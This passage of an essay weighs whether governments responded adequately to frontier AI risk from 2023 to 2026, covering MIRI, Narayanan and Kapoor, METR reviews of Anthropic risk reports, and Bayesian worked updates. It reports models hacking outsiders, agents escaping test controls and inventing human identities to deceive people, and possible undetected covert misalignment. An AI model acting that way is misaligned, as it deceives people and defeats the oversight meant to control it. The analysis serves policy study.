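The bleakest view comes from MIRI. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) wrote that the speed of AI progress had caught governments and voters "flat-footed". Their co-author Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI's research programme, and Muehlhauser had described him in 2013 as famously pessimistic about leaders' handling of AI. *The Problem* argues that AI will not stop at human ability, and that systems far beyond it will very likely pursue goals, very likely the wrong ones, so building them would be lethally dangerous. It holds that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could still prevent a catastrophe.

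By that standard governments have hardly started, because none has limited how capable a model may become. But this verdict depends much more on how great the danger is than on what officials did. Bensinger and colleagues would consider the response inadequate even if every government had kept every promise it made at Bletchley. Someone who doubts that highly capable systems will probably pursue the wrong goals can accept the same facts about governments and see no emergency.

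Yudkowsky has also made an argument about why institutions fail that needs no assumptions about AI. His 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria* describes several ways a society can fail to make an obvious improvement. The people who decide may gain little from deciding well, they may lack information that someone else has, or the system may be stuck in a way that everyone could fix together but nobody can fix alone.

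All of these problems appear in the response to frontier AI. A governor who signs a strict law takes the blame for lost business and gets no credit for a disaster that never happens. This may help explain why legislators and governors removed the shutdown duty, New York's ban on unreasonably risky models and California's audits. Biden's reporting duty lasted 448 days. Each developer says it can't slow down alone, and subscribers sued when the developers talked about slowing down together.

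The worst problem may be that officials lack independent information. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' statements about loss of control are too general for anyone to verify or disprove, and that no company makes public claims covering all the important questions. Officials therefore depend on companies to tell them what happened and what it means. Anthropic, for example, wrote to Congress that the cases of its models hacking outsiders were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and were not evidence of misaligned goals, then walked the letter back itself.

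Competition makes it harder to give the public evidence about frontier AI. Anthropic told METR that it had redacted evidence about its use of AI in research to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. That is a legitimate reason, and perhaps a safety reason too, since faster rivals are part of the danger. But the evidence that would best inform the public is also the evidence competitors would most like to have. A government inspector could see this material without publishing it, which is one of the better arguments for putting public employees inside the companies.

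Optimists can answer that such institutions do sometimes act. EU negotiators kept rules for models despite objections from France and Germany. Illinois enacted the audits that California had dropped, and the federal bills of late 2026 would bring back powers stronger than anything in SB 1047. Any explanation of why nothing changes has to account for these cases too. But most of the revived measures are still bills, and the Illinois audits do not start until 2028.

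Bailey, who does not advocate heavy regulation, thinks the pessimists' case grows stronger with time because the gap between AI and the institutions governing it compounds. AI systems already help write their successors, and Anthropic has said that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the company's code. If each generation speeds up the next while agencies hire at their usual pace, a one-year delay leaves them further behind in 2027 than it did in 2024. A government could reduce the effect by hiring faster or using AI in its own testing.

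Pessimists also doubt that governments can learn from an AI disaster as they have from others. The 1938 drug law came too late for the people who had already died, but it protected those who came after. Passing laws after a disaster works when society survives and can fix the fault, but it fails if the first serious accident spreads an engineered virus or leaves an AI system that no one can stop. The incidents of 2026 are somewhat encouraging because small failures came before a large one, though officials can learn only from the small failures they hear about.

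### The case that restraint was right

A third group thinks that governments were right to do little, because there was little to prevent. The best-known statement of the view behind this position is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to change society over decades, much as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt new tools, especially for risky work. They want governments to gather evidence and make society more resilient, and they oppose drastic limits meant to prevent a hypothetical superintelligence. On that view, Newsom's veto of SB 1047 was reasonable, and Britain lost nothing by not writing a bill.

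Later judgements about risk support this position. In November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models of mid-July were low. If those models posed little risk, the much weaker ones of 2023 to 2025 presumably posed even less. A strict licensing law in 2023 would have imposed costs for years without preventing any likely catastrophe.

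Slow adoption is less reassuring about the dangers that concern governments most. A hospital may take ten years to trust an AI system with its patients, but criminals can use one without a procurement process, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside their developer's own test. In *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, an article for the technology site Techdirt, Moody (2026) objects that the word "rogue" unhelpfully treats software as human. He has a point about the word, but one of the three major escapes he describes happened in cyber tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, where agents invented human identities and used them to try to trick people. Engineering controls can fail dangerously without any rebellion by the software, and these controls failed at an institution that specialises in testing.

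If governments were right to wait because risk was low, they also need a way to tell when it no longer is, and a measure ready by then. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July 2026 models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The risk was probably still low at that point, but the signal that should have ended the waiting may already have come.

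The advocates of restraint are therefore closer to some of their opponents than they may seem. Testing institutes, incident reports and access for outside researchers help establish how large the danger is, and Narayanan and Kapoor favour gathering that kind of evidence. Their position is a much better argument for having no licensing law than for limiting CAISI's budget to $10 million.

### Why four years without a catastrophe prove little

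The absence of a catastrophe doesn't necessarily mean that anybody's policy succeeded. The best argument for this caution comes from METR's review of another part of the same Anthropic report. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave as their best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was indeed low. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and much less to safeguards or alignment training. They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was light and based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto it but removed nothing.

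Anthropic's argument has a similar weak point. Its *Risk Report* (2026) claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. If a model were misaligned throughout and nobody had noticed, the report claims only that the company is "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm. It also lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". If models gain strong covert capabilities, the safety case will depend much more on the part the company is least confident about.

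According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the document, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers against chemical and biological misuse, which it had not noticed at the time. Nothing terrible seems to have come of it, but neither the classifier nor any government can be credited with that.

Four years without a catastrophe are only weak evidence that the safeguards around frontier AI are good, as an illustrative calculation shows. Suppose someone thinks the safeguards are equally likely to be good or bad. Suppose also that models are still so limited that the chance of a catastrophe over four years is 1 per cent with bad safeguards and 0.1 per cent with good ones. Four years without a catastrophe are then almost as likely with bad safeguards (99 per cent) as with good ones (99.9 per cent), so this person should raise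 the probability that the safeguards are good only from 50 per cent to 50.2 per cent.

If models had been capable enough for bad safeguards to cause a catastrophe half the time, four years without one would have raised the probability of good safeguards to 67 per cent. The absence of disaster is therefore informative only once models are dangerous enough to cause one. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025) similarly considers most current models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones.

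### A worked update

The same method can be used on governments. Let "adequate" mean that governments will respond adequately if AI becomes much more dangerous, and "inadequate" that they won't. Bayes' rule says that

odds after seeing the record = odds before × P(record | adequate) ÷ P(record | inadequate).

This illustrative calculation starts with a 50 per cent probability that governments can respond adequately to frontier AI. A pessimist might think that capable governments would have produced a record this weak only 10 per cent of the time, and inadequate ones 40 per cent of the time. The odds then fall from even to 1 to 4 (0.1 ÷ 0.4), a probability of 20 per cent. An optimist impressed by early action and the shift of 2026 might reverse the two figures and reach 80 per cent. The advocate of restraint thinks that sensible and negligent governments were equally likely to do little about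 a low risk, so the probability stays at 50 per cent.

The third answer exposes an assumption in the other two, namely that behaviour when the stakes are low predicts behaviour when they are high. Let t be the probability that it does. If it doesn't, the record is equally likely under both hypotheses, say 25 per cent. The pessimist's two likelihoods become

P(record | adequate) = 0.1t + 0.25(1 − t)

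P(record | inadequate) = 0.4t + 0.25(1 − t).

With t at 50 per cent, these come to 0.175 and 0.325, so a starting probability of 50 per cent falls to 35 per cent instead of 20. The table gives the updated probability of an adequate response for two starting probabilities.

| Starting probability | Reading of the record | t = 100% | t = 50% | t = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Pessimist's | 20% | 35% | 47% |
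| 50% | Optimist's | 80% | 65% | 53% |
| 25% | Pessimist's | 8% | 15% | 23% |
| 25% | Optimist's | 57% | 38% | 27% |

Two people who start with the same view but judge the record differently can end up 60 points apart if the past is a perfect guide to the future, but at most six points apart if it is a poor one. In the second case, their starting views matter more than anything governments did in four years, and much of the argument about whether Bletchley or SB 53 was a triumph or a failure has little bearing on the future. Anyone who is very confident either way because of the record must be assuming that the past is a good guide (a high t), and should be able to say why.

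### Which habits would survive higher stakes

Governments may well behave differently when they are truly alarmed. In early 2020 many of them closed schools and businesses within weeks, although few had planned to. Higher stakes could also make them behave worse. The more powerful AI becomes, the more a government may fear letting a rival develop it first, and the more revenue companies stand to lose from a pause. So a low t would not necessarily be good news.

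The events of 2026 are the best available evidence, because the stakes rose in public view. Within about ten weeks of the Mythos announcement, an administration that disliked regulation had used compulsory powers against an American company. This suggests that officials' willingness to act can change quickly, and that their reluctance in 2024 and 2025 was a poor guide to what they would do later. The response to the July break-in was less encouraging, since Congress had not passed a law four months later.

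Governments can become willing to act faster than they can build the capacity to do so. The pandemic illustrates this too, because the CDC's first test kits were faulty and alarm in February 2020 could not quickly produce a working testing system. AI oversight needs evaluators, legal rights of access and agreed definitions of a reportable incident, which all take time to put in place. If officials can't learn what a company's models are doing while the risk is low, they probably still won't be able to when it is high.

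It therefore makes sense to use a different t for each kind of evidence. Suppose a pessimist treats dropped bills and thin capacity as equally bad signs, and gives both the likelihoods of 10 and 40 per cent used above. The t might be 20 per cent for political reluctance and 80 per cent for thin capacity. Starting from even odds, the dropped bills alone would lower the probability of an adequate response to 44 per cent, and thin capacity alone would lower it to 26 per cent. On these assumptions, the EU evaluation unit's staff of 36 is a much worse sign than the veto of SB 1047.
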